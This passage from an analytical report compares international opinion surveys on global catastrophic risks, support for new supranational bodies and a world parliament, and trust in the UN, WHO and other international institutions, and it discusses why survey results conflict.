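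AI came last of the seven risks by a wide margin. ComRes described the risk as an AI that could gain superhuman knowledge and make independent decisions that might threaten humanity. Only 16 percent of respondents put it in their top three, and 47 percent ranked it last. A small majority, 53 percent, agreed that it could be a global catastrophic risk.

ComRes repeated the survey in April 2018 with 10,030 adults, adding Russia and Sweden. Political violence had become the most widespread concern, at 88 percent (Savanta, 2018), and concern about it was especially high in Russia and Germany. Climate change worried 89 percent of people in developing countries and 81 percent in developed ones.

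Pandemics ranked fifth among people's concerns in 2017 but were near the top by 2020. In Pew Research Center's *Despite Pandemic, Many Europeans Still See Climate Change as Greatest Threat* (2020), a median of roughly seven in ten people across 14 rich countries called the spread of infectious diseases a major threat to their country, and about as many said the same of climate change. Pew asked about each threat separately instead of having people rank them, so we can't measure how much concern grew by comparing the two surveys. But COVID-19 is the obvious reason so many people saw disease as a major threat.

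AI has moved up among people's concerns since 2017 without a comparable disaster. In 2026 the British research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their main concerns for the next five years. Just over a third included the development of AI, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry (GZERO Media, 2026). GZERO lists inflation, war and climate change before AI.

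These worries about AI only partly concern catastrophe. Job losses were among the most common fears, along with misuse and the loss of human control over advanced systems, so some people who named AI were thinking of their own careers. Concern also differed between countries. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better, while Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. These differences could matter for a treaty, because governments whose citizens mainly see AI as a danger may want limits that governments with more optimistic citizens would resist.

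### Would people create a new body?

People can believe a threat is serious without supporting international cooperation, so ComRes also asked about cooperation in 2017. It told people that a supranational organisation consists of member countries and "does not replace national governments", but puts global interests above those of nation-states. It gave the EU, NATO and the UN as examples. It then asked whether a new supranational organisation should be created "to make enforceable global decisions to address ...".

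Seventy-one percent said yes, with 31 percent answering "yes, definitely" and 40 percent "yes, maybe". Another 21 percent said no, and 8 percent didn't know. In Germany, 62 percent said yes, but only 17 percent said "definitely". Support was highest in India, where 84 percent said yes and 46 percent said "definitely". The survey shows that few people in these countries rejected the idea outright in 2017 and perhaps a third were committed to it.

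ComRes found that people with confidence in existing institutions were more likely to want a new one. Among those confident that the UN could respond effectively to global risks, 77 percent wanted a new organisation, compared with 65 percent of those who weren't confident. Among people who thought the present international system could make the necessary decisions, 79 percent wanted a new organisation, compared with 67 percent of those who thought it couldn't.

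These results fit the idea that some people favour international bodies, old and new, and others don't. They also suggest that support doesn't strictly require trust, since nearly two thirds of people without confidence in the UN would still have created another body with more power. Some of them may have wanted to replace the UN, and others may have agreed because the proposal required nothing of them.

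Support for a new body was slightly lower in later waves, at 69 percent in 2018. That year, ComRes also asked which problem such a body should handle. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Survey on global governance finds continued support for supranational decision-making*, 30 percent chose weapons of mass destruction, 20 percent political violence and 16 percent climate change. The first two have traditionally been the UN's responsibility, so many people wanted a new organisation to do work that the UN already has.

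For the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks and International Collaboration* (2020), the polling company Novus asked a similar question in the same ten countries, with 10,154 interviews in total according to Opulens' *Global Risk Society*. Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* (2020) reports that an average of 67 percent agreed that a new organisation should make binding decisions on global risks. Agreement ranged from 89 percent in India to 51 percent in Sweden.

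Part of the decline from 71 to 69 to 67 percent comes from adding Sweden, which the first figure doesn't include. Without Sweden, the 2020 average is about 69 percent. Support rose by 2 to 5 points between 2017 and 2020 in India, China, South Africa and Brazil, so it must have fallen elsewhere. The ten country figures for 2020 should add up to about 670. Subtracting those four countries (321) and Sweden (51) leaves 298 for Australia, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Russia's figure can't have been below Sweden's, so the other four averaged at most about 62 percent, down from 66 percent in 2017.

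The small overall change probably combines a modest rise in large developing countries with a fall in rich Western ones. This is tentative, because the pollster changed between the two surveys and the wording changed from "enforceable" to "binding".

### One survey, several levels of support

In an August and September 2025 survey for the Rockefeller Foundation, Focaldata asked the same people several questions about cooperation. The share giving a pro-cooperation answer ranged from 28 to 93 percent, depending on the question.

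| What Focaldata asked | Pro-cooperation answer |
|---|---|
| How important is cooperation to addressing each of 17 issues? | 80 to 93% very or somewhat important |
| Would you support cooperation if it proved it could solve global problems? | About 75% agree |
| Should your country cooperate on global challenges even if it means compromising on some national interests? | 55% agree |
| Should it compromise, or pursue its own interests even when others disagree? | 44% prefer compromise |
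| Is cooperation in your household's interests today? | 42% yes |
| Which description best fits your general attitude? | 28% "essential for global stability and prosperity" |

The highest support for international cooperation comes from a question that mentioned no trade-offs, offered no neutral answer and counted "somewhat important" as support. Food and water security came top at 93 percent. Pandemics reached 91 percent, nuclear and other arms control 88 percent and climate change 86 percent, while protecting cultural traditions came last at 80 percent. Because support was this high for all 17 very different issues, the results give little indication of where people would accept a treaty. AI wasn't on the list, but the nearest item, "cybersecurity and digital governance", got 88 percent.

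The 28 percent figure, by contrast, understates support for cooperation because it counts only people who chose "essential," the strongest of several descriptions. Another 37 percent called cooperation important but said it should not override national interests. Together these groups make up 65 percent of the sample.

The 55 and 44 percent figures are more useful than the 93 percent figure for predicting support for an agreement with real obligations, because they come from questions that mention a sacrifice. But neither question specifies how large the sacrifice would be.

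The 55 percent figure also includes wide differences between countries. Eighty-one percent of Indians agreed that their country should cooperate even if that somewhat harmed its interests, compared with 61 percent of Americans, 49 percent of people in France and 34 percent in Japan. In the United States, agreement was 77 percent among people planning to vote Democrat and 50 percent among those planning to vote Republican. Only 28 percent of the Republicans disagreed, and the rest were neutral.

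Neutrality matters here because, in Putnam's account of negotiation, it is the committed opponents of an agreement who narrow the range of deals a government can ratify. Opposition was concentrated among supporters of a few parties. About a third of supporters of Alternative for Germany and France's National Rally disagreed with the statement, as did 41 percent of Reform UK supporters. These voters can't block a treaty alone, but they could if undecided voters joined them.

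The Rockefeller Foundation's report concludes that support will last only if cooperation visibly improves people's lives. Among those who thought cooperation served their household's interests, 66 percent backed it even if their country had to give something up, compared with 42 or 43 percent of everyone else. Support was also 18 points higher among people who were optimistic about their national economy than among pessimists.

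That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the survey didn't vary the benefits people expected. Someone who already likes cooperation will probably also say that it benefits their household. The optimists were also 50 percentage points more likely than the pessimists to trust their national government, which suggests that some people are satisfied with politics in general, or give positive answers to most questions. Visible benefits may well increase support, but showing that they do would require an experiment that told only some people about them.

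Focaldata repeated the survey in the same 34 countries in July and August 2026. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *New Global Poll* (2026), 69 percent of people thought the world had got worse over the past year. Fifty-seven percent supported cooperation even if their own country lost something by it, two points more than the year before. Preventing wars and conflicts was the most common choice of priority for joint work, and a majority looked more to countries acting together than to their own government to deal with it. Trust in six international institutions also rose.

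That small rise combined an increase in wealthier economies with a decrease in developing ones. Support was 55 percent in both groups in 2025, and a year later it was 61 percent in the wealthier group and 53 percent in the developing one. Focaldata's global figure isn't weighted by population. Most of the world's people live in developing countries, so a weighted figure might well have shown a fall.

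The 2026 survey also included a leading question. Focaldata told people about the projected human toll of recent cuts to foreign aid, and majorities in all 34 countries then favoured reversing the cuts or giving more. Voters who hear mainly about the cost to taxpayers might answer differently.

### Did internationalism revive in 2026?

Global Nation gives a more dramatic account of the same period. In its yearly Ipsos survey, about 22,000 people in 31 countries respond to the statements on taxes and on enforcement by international bodies, and also say whether they consider themselves more citizens of the world than of their own country.

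Agreement with all three fell between 2024 and 2025. *Global Solidarity in 2025* (Hope, 2025) reports that 52 percent supported enforcement by international bodies, an "8% drop", and 31 percent supported taxes, also an 8 percent drop. These are relative changes. In percentage points, support for enforcement fell by four or five and support for taxes by about three. The share who felt more like world citizens fell by about one point, to 31 percent.

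Support for enforcement changed far more than average in some countries. It fell from 54 to 45 percent in Great Britain and from 59 to 48 percent in Argentina. Hope counts seven countries where enforcement lost majority support. One is France, where support fell from 54 to 50 percent. With about 1,000 interviews in each year, chance alone could explain that fall.

The trend reversed in 2026, when Global Nation found that agreement with each statement had risen by six or seven points. Four in ten people now felt more like citizens of the world, slightly more wanted their taxes to help solve global problems, and nearly two thirds supported enforcement. All three measures rose in 24 of the 31 countries. Agreement also grew in every generation and among people with both low and high levels of education.

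The size of the rise in support for taxes depends on which report supplies the starting figure. The 2026 report puts the previous year's support at "a little over a third", whereas Hope gave 31 percent for the same year. The most likely reason is a change in how Global Nation weights countries. Subtracting Hope's figure from the 2026 figure overstates the increase.

Still, a shift of six or seven points is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size. Global Nation attributes it at least partly to a backlash against the United States, citing American threats to Greenland and Canada, the use of force against the leaders of Venezuela and Iran, and trade wars. On this view, people who had taken international rules for granted began to value them when a powerful country broke them.

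None of the three statements mentions the United States, so the survey can't show that American conduct changed anyone's answers. If the explanation is right, internationalism should have grown most where people felt most threatened by the United States or turned most sharply against it, and other data can show whether it did.

Canada faced direct threats to its territory, yet agreement with one of the statements fell there. A threat might also make Canadians feel more Canadian and so less likely to call themselves citizens of the world first, so the drop doesn't refute the theory. Agreement with two of the three statements fell in Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, European allies with plenty of reason to worry that the United States is unreliable.

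Data on opinions of the United States offer slightly more support for the theory. Pew Research Center (2026) found double-digit falls in favourable views of the United States in Indonesia, Italy, Nigeria, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey. Ipsos surveyed all of these except Nigeria, and none of the five is among the six countries that Global Nation names as showing a decline on any statement. That fits the theory, but if five of the surveyed countries were picked at random, there would be about a 31 percent chance that none was among those six. A better test would compare the size of the fall in Pew's survey with the size of the rise in Ipsos's for each country.

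Global Nation cites the April 2026 election defeat of Viktor Orbán, Hungary's nationalist prime minister, as part of the reason nationalist politics was losing its appeal. But the defeat came too late to affect survey answers outside China, because Ipsos had finished interviewing everywhere else by 6 March.

Middle-income countries supply about 80 percent of Global Nation's global score, so its rise of six or seven points can't have come from rich countries alone. Focaldata, however, found that support in developing countries fell slightly over a similar period. The surveys differ in questions, countries and dates, and Global Nation's middle-income samples consist largely of urban, connected people. Democracy Without Borders' *Survey finds rising support for global solidarity and cooperation* (2026) reports that India had the largest rise of any country in the share of people calling themselves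 citizens of the world first, to 57 percent, but Ipsos interviewed only about 500 people there.

The two surveys agree more closely about rich countries, where Focaldata's six-point rise could more easily be a reaction to American conduct. Many of these countries have long relied on the United States for protection, and they arguably had the most to lose when it became less predictable. But wars and economic anxiety might have had the same effect on opinion, whoever caused them.

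A change in the survey itself is harder to rule out. Hope notes that attitudes like these usually move very slowly, so a fall and then a larger rise within two years is surprising. Global Nation treats the breadth of the increase as a sign of its importance, but a change in who joins online panels, or in how readily respondents agree with statements, could also raise agreement across most groups at once. Another year of data would help, as would an experiment in which a random half of respondents read about recent American actions before answering.

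### How much authority would people give?

Global Nation's statement about enforcement does not specify who would do the enforcing. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) tests a much more ambitious idea, using a survey experiment to compare support for different kinds of world government. The fieldwork ran from 2017 to 2021. According to the University of Oxford's politics department (DPIR), the survey had more than 42,000 respondents in 17 countries, which together contain over half the world's population.

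Democracy Without Borders' *New research*, the researchers' summary of their study, reports majority support almost everywhere except the United States for a democratic world government focused on global issues such as climate change, war and poverty. This finding is striking because politicians and scholars tend to dismiss world government as something nobody wants. But it applies only to a government that citizens elect and that leaves domestic matters alone. That is much easier to like than a "world government" without further description, which might bring a global dictatorship to mind.

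People were less enthusiastic about a simpler proposal in September 2025. For Democracy Without Borders' *Global Public Opinion on a World Parliament* (2026), the polling company Nira Data asked more than 117,000 people in 101 countries whether they would support "a citizen-elected World Parliament to handle global issues". With countries weighted by population, 40 percent supported it, 27 percent opposed it and 33 percent did neither. Democracy Without Borders campaigns for such a parliament, but it cautions that most people have probably never considered the idea.

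The neutral answer accounts for part of the gap between the 40 percent who supported the parliament and the 71 percent who wanted a new enforcement body in 2017. Nira Data offered a neutral option where ComRes offered "yes, maybe", and many unsure people would have chosen whichever was available. Excluding people without a clear view narrows the gap, with 60 percent supporting the parliament and 77 percent the 2017 body. The remaining difference could come from the eight years between the surveys, the much wider range of countries, or a parliament sounding more like a government than an organisation does.

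Support for a world parliament was strongest in the least free countries. Supporters outnumbered opponents by an average of 17 percentage points in countries that the survey report classes as not free, but by only 4 points in free ones. Opponents outnumbered supporters in 16 countries, all of them free. The survey didn't ask people for their reasons, but Democracy Without Borders suggests that people under authoritarian rule may see a world parliament as a route to democracy, while people in free countries may fear losing some of the democracy they have. If so, part of the support in countries such as Cuba and Egypt reflects a wish for elections rather than for stronger global rules.

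The same pattern appeared within countries. People with below-average incomes supported the parliament by a margin of 23 points, while those with above-average incomes opposed it by 18. Highly educated people were almost evenly divided, although they are the most internationalist group on all three of Global Nation's statements. Apparently many people who are comfortable with existing international institutions don't want to replace them with something more powerful.

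That is a problem for anyone hoping to build a strong new authority through treaties, because several of the countries whose money and power it would need are among the least willing. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 10 points in the United Kingdom, 8 in the United States and 6 in Australia. In a 2017 ComRes survey, between 65 and 69 percent of respondents in those three countries said they would definitely or maybe create a new organisation to make enforceable decisions on global risks.

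## How much do people trust international institutions, and why?

In most countries with polling, more people like the UN than dislike it, and majorities worldwide have at least some trust in it and in the WHO. This goodwill is usually mild and varies widely between countries. People seem to judge these institutions partly by how much they trust their own government or other people in general.

### Current levels

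Fagan and Armeli report on interviews with 45,658 people in 37 countries between February and May 2026. Across these countries, a median of 55 percent had a favourable opinion of the UN and a median of 37 percent had an unfavourable one. Swedes were the most favourable, at 74 percent, followed by Kenyans and Indonesians at 72 percent. Israelis were the least favourable, at 18 percent. Unfavourable opinions also outnumbered favourable ones in Pakistan, Greece, Japan, Turkey, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

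Most favourable opinions of the UN are only somewhat favourable. Pew Research Center found that 11 percent of people in the United States had a very favourable opinion of the UN and 17 percent had a very unfavourable one. In France the figures were 9 and 14 percent. More people in both countries liked the UN than disliked it, but its strong critics outnumbered its strong supporters. In Kenya, strong supporters outnumbered strong critics, by 26 percent to 12 percent.

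People can view an institution favourably without relying on it, so the trust questions in Focaldata's 34-country survey come closer to the expectation that matters here. The figures below are from *Poll shows rising trust in global institutions* (Shalal, 2026) and combine people who have "a great deal" of trust with those who have "some".

| Institution | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
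| World Health Organization | 61% | 69% | +8 |
| United Nations | 58% | 62% | +4 |
| World Trade Organization | 50% | 57% | +7 |
| World Bank | 46% | 55% | +9 |
| International Criminal Court | 48% | 54% | +6 |
| International Monetary Fund | 43% | 51% | +8 |

The Rockefeller Foundation first reported the 2025 results as 60 percent for the WHO and 44 percent for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a difference of one percentage point in each case.

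The regional figures don't fit very well with the idea that people trust the financial bodies less than the WHO because the IMF attaches unpopular conditions to its loans while the WHO fights disease. In 2025, 70 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa trusted the IMF, compared with 39 percent in Western Europe (Euronews, 2025). Yet several African countries have had to raise taxes or cut spending under IMF programmes, and Western Europeans have had much less recent experience of them. Africans trusted the International Criminal Court just as much, although its early cases all concerned African countries. Focaldata's online panels probably over-represent urban and well-connected Africans, who may have a better opinion of such bodies, but the distortion would have to be very large to explain a gap of 31 points.

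People who trust an institution don't always want it in charge. In the 2026 survey, 62 percent of people trusted the UN, but only 52 percent were comfortable with it taking a leading role in world affairs. More people were comfortable with Canada (60 percent) and Japan (58 percent) taking such a role.

Even so, people may well trust the UN more than their national governments. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that an average of 40 percent of people across OECD countries have high or moderately high trust in their national government. The OECD and Focaldata surveyed different sets of countries and used different answer scales, so the size of the gap between their results means little. But Vision of Humanity's *Is public trust in the UN falling?*, an analysis of several survey series, also ranks the UN above national governments.

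### Is trust rising or falling?

Pew's 2026 results appear to contradict Focaldata's. Fagan and Armeli of Pew found that favourable opinion of the UN had fallen significantly in ten countries and risen in only one, Sri Lanka. A few weeks later, Reuters reported that Focaldata had found increased trust in the UN and five other institutions.

Pew Research Center's *United Nations seen favorably by many across 25 countries* (2025) found that a median of 61 percent viewed the UN favorably. A year later the median was 55 percent, but the difference between the two figures isn't a trend, because the 2026 survey included 12 places that the 2025 survey did not. Favorable views in those places ranged from 67 percent in the Philippines and Thailand to 20 percent in the West Bank and East Jerusalem. In principle, adding them could have lowered the median even if nobody had changed their mind.

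The median for the original 25 countries also fell, from 61 to 55 percent, but this six-point drop is misleading because the middle country changed from Poland in 2025 to Australia in 2026. Opinion fell by one point in Poland and by eight in Australia. The plain average of the 25 countries fell by about four points, from 57.5 to 53.3 percent, and opinion fell in 22 of them.

The size of a fall also depends on the starting year. Pew measured six of its ten falls from 2025, when opinion of the UN was high in several places. Favourable opinion in Nigeria went from 69 percent in 2024 to 80 percent in 2025 and then 63 percent in 2026, so the largest fall on the list followed a rise of 11 points. An unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one, even if underlying opinion is steady. Two of the ten falls become rises when measured from 2024. Between 2024 and 2026, favourable opinion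 rose from 52 to 54 percent in the United States and from 44 to 49 percent in South Africa, though far more South Africans gave no answer in 2024.

Over a longer period the decline is clearer. Pew surveyed 14 countries in both 2021 and 2026, and favourable opinion of the UN fell in all of them, from an average of 66 percent to 57 percent. Starting from 2021 makes the fall look steeper, because opinion had improved since summer 2020 in ten of the 12 countries with figures for both years. The Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual survey by a public relations firm, measures trust and shows a similar but smaller decline. According to Vision of Humanity, trust in the UN fell in 23 of 27 countries between late 2021 and late 2024. The two surveys differ on some countries, such as Spain, which had one of the largest falls in Pew's data but a slight rise in Edelman's.

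Pew and Focaldata differ in almost every respect that could affect a trend.

| | Pew Research Center | Focaldata |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the UN | Favourable or unfavourable opinion | How much trust |
| Interviews in 2025 | January to April | August and September |
| Interviews in 2026 | February to May | July and August |
| Countries in 2026 | 37 | 34 |
| Respondents | Mainly random samples, by telephone or face to face | Online panels with quotas |
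| Result for the UN | Down in ten countries, up in one | Up from 58 to 62 percent overall |

The choice of countries can't explain the conflict. Focaldata's *Public support for principles of international cooperation across 34 countries* (2026) covers 27 of the countries in Pew's survey, including eight of the ten where Pew found a significant fall. Pew surveyed 22 of these 27 in both years, and favourable opinion there fell by an average of almost five points. If trust hadn't changed in the 27 shared countries, it would have had to rise by an average of about 19 points in the other seven, which include China, Morocco and Norway, to lift Focaldata's overall figure by four points. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since Focaldata interviewed more than 35,000 people each year.

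Both surveys could be right if opinion of the UN fell between the spring and late summer of 2025, stayed low until the following spring and recovered by July 2026. The war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 might explain such a recovery. People may at first have blamed the UN for failing to prevent the war, then valued it more as the fighting spread. However, Global Nation found a sharp rise in internationalist attitudes in interviews that ended by early March almost everywhere. These attitudes differ from trust in the UN, but they are similar enough that the rise makes a low point that spring less likely.

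A difference in wording might also matter. People angry with the UN over a war could view it unfavourably but still have "some trust" in its agencies to deliver food. Yet Edelman also asks about trust, and its overall results moved in the same direction as Pew's until 2024, so trust and favourability normally move together.

Sampling is the most suspect difference between the surveys. Focaldata and Ipsos, which interviewed people for Global Nation, both rely mainly on online panels and found rises in 2026. Pew mostly used random samples and found falls. Trust also rose in all six institutions Focaldata asked about, though they have little in common. If a change in the panels pushed up all the answers, trust in the UN could actually have fallen. The UN gained four points, while the other five institutions gained almost eight on average. Subtracting that average from the UN's gain would leave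 a fall of between three and four points, close to what Pew found.

This explanation also has a weakness. If panel members had simply become readier to give positive answers, they should have become more optimistic about the economy too, but the Rockefeller Foundation reports that economic optimism fell in 27 of the 34 countries over the same year.

The conflict between the Pew and Focaldata results remains partly unexplained. Pew's result is the better guide to opinion of the UN because its samples are better, but it doesn't apply to the other five institutions. Comparing the surveys country by country would help most. Pew found falls of 17 points in Nigeria and 13 in South Korea. If Focaldata's respondents in those two countries reported more trust than before, timing would have to account for a large difference between the surveys.

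### Performance and procedure

The most obvious reason to trust an institution is that it does its job well. People may also trust it because it makes decisions fairly, whatever the results. Ines, the fictional nurse in Lisbon, distrusts the WHO because she thinks it gives in to powerful members. Her complaint is about how it makes decisions, so a successful vaccination campaign might not change her mind.

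Experiments suggest that people care about both the procedures and the performance of international organisations. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, gave people in four countries descriptions of international organisations with randomly varied qualities. Good procedures and good performance each raised the organisations' perceived legitimacy. Fewer of these qualities affected the perceived legitimacy of climate bodies than of economic ones.

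Outside experiments, opinion sometimes shifts after events that reflect on an institution. In Japan, the share of people who viewed the UN favourably fell from 47 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in the summer of 2020, during the first months of COVID-19, then rose to 41 percent by the following spring. In Israel, the share fell from 31 percent in spring 2023 to 21 percent in spring 2024. The Hamas attack of 7 October and the start of the war in Gaza came between the two surveys. Vision of Humanity attributes the fall to a growing belief among Israelis that the UN is biased against them.

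The UN is also unpopular among Palestinians, many of whom felt it had abandoned them. In 2024 polls, only about 13 percent were satisfied with its performance in the war. The two publics could both call the UN a failure but want opposite things from it, which is a problem for any plan to restore trust by having the UN act more decisively.

Satisfaction with the UN was higher in Gaza (24 percent) than in the West Bank (5 percent), even though Gaza suffered far more. This may be because people in Gaza were more likely to depend on UN food, schools and clinics, and so judged the UN partly on the help they had received. Few people elsewhere have that kind of contact with it. In a 2020 global survey that Vision of Humanity cites, a majority said they knew little about the UN and felt it was distant from everyday life.

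People who know little about an institution can't easily judge its performance, but most of them still answer questions about it, so they must be basing their answers on something else.

### Trust extrapolation

People may base their trust in international institutions on their opinion of institutions closer to home. Someone who hardly knows what the WHO does may assume that its officials are probably about as honest as officials at home.

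In *The social legitimacy of international organisations*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2015) tested three explanations of why people trust the UN. People might extrapolate from their trust in domestic political institutions, or they might trust the UN because it represents their interests or because it performs well. Using country-level data and responses to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, they found support for extrapolation and performance but little for representation. They concluded that confidence in the UN depends partly on trust in domestic institutions, which the UN has little to do with and can hardly change.

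The pattern also holds across regions. Vision of Humanity notes that people in Scandinavia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa tend to trust both the UN and their national institutions, while people in Latin America and the Middle East tend to distrust both. Between 1999 and 2022, trust in governments and parliaments fell significantly, while trust in the UN fell more slowly.

Correlations like these can't show which attitude comes first. An experiment by Brosius and colleagues provides better evidence. Asking Europeans about their national government first generally lowered the trust they reported in the EU.

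Extrapolation still leaves a lot unexplained. In Focaldata's 2026 survey, trust was 18 points higher for the WHO than for the IMF. The same people, living under the same governments, rated both bodies, so they must have distinguished between them in some way. They didn't necessarily know much about either. Some may have been reacting to the names, since "health" is a more appealing word than "monetary".

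Distrust of one's own government could raise trust in an international body. A person who thinks their country's courts are corrupt may hope that an outside court will restrain the judges. This may partly explain why support for a world parliament was strongest in the least free countries. Since trust in national and international institutions usually rises and falls together, people who distrust their government but trust international bodies are probably a minority, though they may be common in countries where people fear the government.

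### Social trust

Trust in national and international institutions could also be correlated because both depend on social trust, the belief that most people can be trusted. Someone who expects strangers to keep their word has less reason to expect foreign governments to cheat or distant officials to be corrupt.

Pew Research Center's *Around the world, people who trust others are more supportive* draws on telephone interviews with 14,276 adults in 14 rich countries in the summer of 2020. In every country, people who said that most people can be trusted were more likely to view the UN favourably. In Germany, 70 percent of them did, compared with 48 percent of people who said that most people can't be trusted. Views of the EU differed in the same way, even outside its borders. In Japan, 54 percent of people who trusted others viewed the EU favourably, compared with 35 percent of those who didn't.

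Social trust was less closely linked to opinions about a specific piece of work. When Pew asked how well the WHO had handled the coronavirus outbreak, people who trusted others were more positive in some countries, including Denmark and Germany. In South Korea they were less positive, with 16 percent saying the WHO had done a good job, compared with 22 percent of those who distrusted others. This fits the distinction between diffuse and specific support, since trusting people may feel goodwill toward an institution without judging its latest decision more leniently.

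The link between social trust and favourable views of the UN is impressively consistent, appearing in all 14 countries, but it may have other causes. Educated people, for example, are often both more trusting and more favourable to the UN. The link also doesn't hold up well in comparisons between countries. In the World Values Survey, only about one person in twenty in Indonesia and the Philippines says that most people can be trusted, yet both countries view the UN more favourably than Germany does. Social trust seems to help explain why some Germans like the UN more than others, but it does little to explain why Indonesians like it more than the Japanese do.

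### Ideology and identity

People may also judge an institution by whether it seems to be on their side. In the United States, 76 percent of liberals and 35 percent of conservatives viewed the UN favourably in 2026. Fagan and Armeli found similar divisions in nine other countries, including Australia, Poland and Turkey. Conservatives who put national sovereignty first have a reason to dislike a body that asks governments to give some of it up.

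The same ideology can lead people to trust an international institution in one country and distrust it in another, depending on whose interests they think it serves. Vision of Humanity cites a 2022 survey of Brazil, Germany, Indonesia and the United States in which only Americans saw the UN as left-leaning. In Spain, Chile, South Korea and several other countries, confidence in the UN has been lower on the far left than on the far right. Parts of the left have long regarded international bodies as instruments of powerful Western states.

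National and ethnic identity can matter as much as ideology. In 2026, 87 percent of Israeli Jews viewed the UN unfavourably, compared with 50 percent of Israeli Arabs. Both groups live in the same state and hear about the same UN resolutions, but most of those resolutions concern a conflict that the two groups view very differently.

Younger people view the UN more favourably than older people in many countries. Among Italians, 76 percent of those under 35 had a favourable opinion, compared with 53 percent of those aged 50 and over, and younger people were also more favourable in 20 other countries. Pew found much the same pattern in earlier surveys. If each generation kept its youthful opinions, favourability should have been rising gradually for years, but in most rich countries it has fallen. People may become less favourable to the UN as they get older, or events may have outweighed the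 arrival of more favourable generations.

### Elite cues

People who don't follow an institution closely can save effort by listening to someone who does. Signals from politicians, experts or organisations that people use to form an opinion are called elite cues. Because citizens rarely deal with the UN or the IMF directly, these cues could in theory have a large effect on their opinions.

Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) report a series of survey experiments in *Legitimacy Politics*. One tested whether praise or criticism of an international organisation affects people's confidence in it. They interviewed almost 10,000 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some, chosen at random, read a message from national governments, civil society groups or the organisation itself that praised or criticised the organisation. Everyone then said how much confidence they had in it.

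Criticism had more effect than praise. Messages from governments and civil society groups also influenced people more than messages from the organisations themselves, presumably because readers discount self-promotion. These results are discouraging for institutions that hope to win over the public with their own publicity. Whether a message concerned procedure or performance made little difference.

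The UN may be harder to discredit than other institutions. According to Vision of Humanity, a 2015 survey in the same three countries found that government criticism of the UN had no statistically significant effect on how legitimate the public considered it. A 2021 survey in ten countries also found that governments' attempts to discredit the UN had little effect. Most people have at least heard of the UN, and a new message probably influences people less when they already have an opinion.

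Vision of Humanity concludes there is little evidence that politicians' hostile rhetoric will significantly reduce trust in the UN. This goes a bit too far, because an experiment presents a message once, while a politician can repeat the same accusation for years. A statement from "governments" also carries less weight than one from the leader of a person's own party.

Democrats and Republicans in the United States have disagreed about the UN since at least the 1970s, and the gap has widened since the late 1990s. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of Republicans who thought their country benefits from UN membership fell from 49 to 42 percent, while the share among Democrats stayed at around 78 percent. Years of repeated criticism from Republican politicians may have caused the fall, or the politicians may have been following their voters.

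Cues can also backfire. In March 2025, shortly after the second Trump administration withdrew from the UN Human Rights Council, Pew Research Center found that favourable opinion of the UN had risen six points in a year among Democrats and hadn't changed among Republicans. Democrats probably warmed to the UN because a president they disliked was attacking it. But between 2025 and 2026, favourable opinion fell from 81 to 76 percent among liberals and barely moved among conservatives, so either the effect faded or something else outweighed it.

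### The gap between elites and citizens

Elites also differ from the public in how much they trust international institutions. Dellmuth and colleagues measured the difference in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. They interviewed several hundred people in leading positions in government, political parties, business, the media, civil society and research. They asked the same question about confidence, for the same six institutions, as the World Values Survey was asking the general public in those countries at the time. Earlier studies had usually compared elites and citizens using different questions asked at different times.

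On average, the elites had moderately high confidence in the institutions, and citizens were more sceptical except in the Philippines. The popularity of international bodies there at the time probably explains the exception. In Pew's 2019 survey, 86 percent of Filipinos had a favourable opinion of the UN, so their elites could not have been much more favourable.

The researchers examined four possible reasons for the gap: economic status, political values, the community people identify with, and trust in domestic political institutions. All four contributed, but trust in domestic institutions mattered most overall, so extrapolation seems to explain part of the difference between elites and citizens as well as differences among citizens. Elites tend to trust their own country's political institutions more than citizens do, perhaps because many of them work in those institutions or benefit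 from them.

This finding weakens the idea that citizens would trust the IMF or the UN as much as elites do if they knew more. Knowledge may matter, but elites, like citizens, appear to be extrapolating. The sizes of the gaps are less certain than their direction, because nobody has a complete list of a country's elites to sample randomly from, so the results depend on which leaders the researchers reached.

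### Does borrowed trust count?

A poll on trust in the WHO may not measure trust in the WHO if many people judge it by their own government. Institutional trust is an expectation about how the institution itself will behave. Suppose a man in Madrid says he trusts the WHO because he has a good opinion of Spain's health ministry. On one view, he has no expectation about the WHO, and the poll has recorded his feeling about the ministry as trust in the WHO. His answer would change if a scandal brought down the health minister, but it might not change if the WHO mishandled an epidemic.

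A defender of the polls can reply that trust nearly always rests on indirect evidence. People who board a plane knowing nothing about the pilot still rely on the pilot, because they trust airlines in general. By the same reasoning, the man in Madrid trusts the WHO if he would follow its advice in an epidemic.

Governments fund the WHO, sit on its governing bodies and choose its director-general, so a citizen who knows that politicians at home are corrupt has some reason to doubt an organisation that answers to politicians from nearly 200 countries. But each national government is only one of many members. If Spaniards and Swedes each judge the WHO by their own government, they will reach different conclusions about the same organisation, and at least one group will be wrong.

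The second view is a more convincing account of what trust is, because the definition covers what people expect and leaves open why they expect it. But the view only applies to people who held the expectation before a pollster asked. Someone who has never thought about the WHO and makes up an answer during the interview isn't relying on it for anything. Existing surveys mostly can't distinguish these respondents from people who already held an expectation, and the experiment by Brosius and colleagues suggests that made-up answers are common enough to affect results even for a body as familiar as the EU.

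Borrowed trust is also likely to be fragile, because an institution can lose it through an election or a corruption case in which it played no part, and has no obvious way to win it back. An institution that has earned trust through its own record can lose some of it after a mistake, but it can still point to the rest of that record.

Researchers could find out how much of this trust is real by interviewing the same people twice, a month apart, and having a randomly chosen half read about an actual success or failure of the WHO in between. People who made up an answer the first time would often give a different one the second time, even without reading anything. People with settled expectations of the WHO based on their views of national politics would answer consistently unless those politics had changed. Comparing the two halves would show how readily these people replace such expectations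 with a judgement of the WHO itself.

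## Will people share the costs of an agreement?

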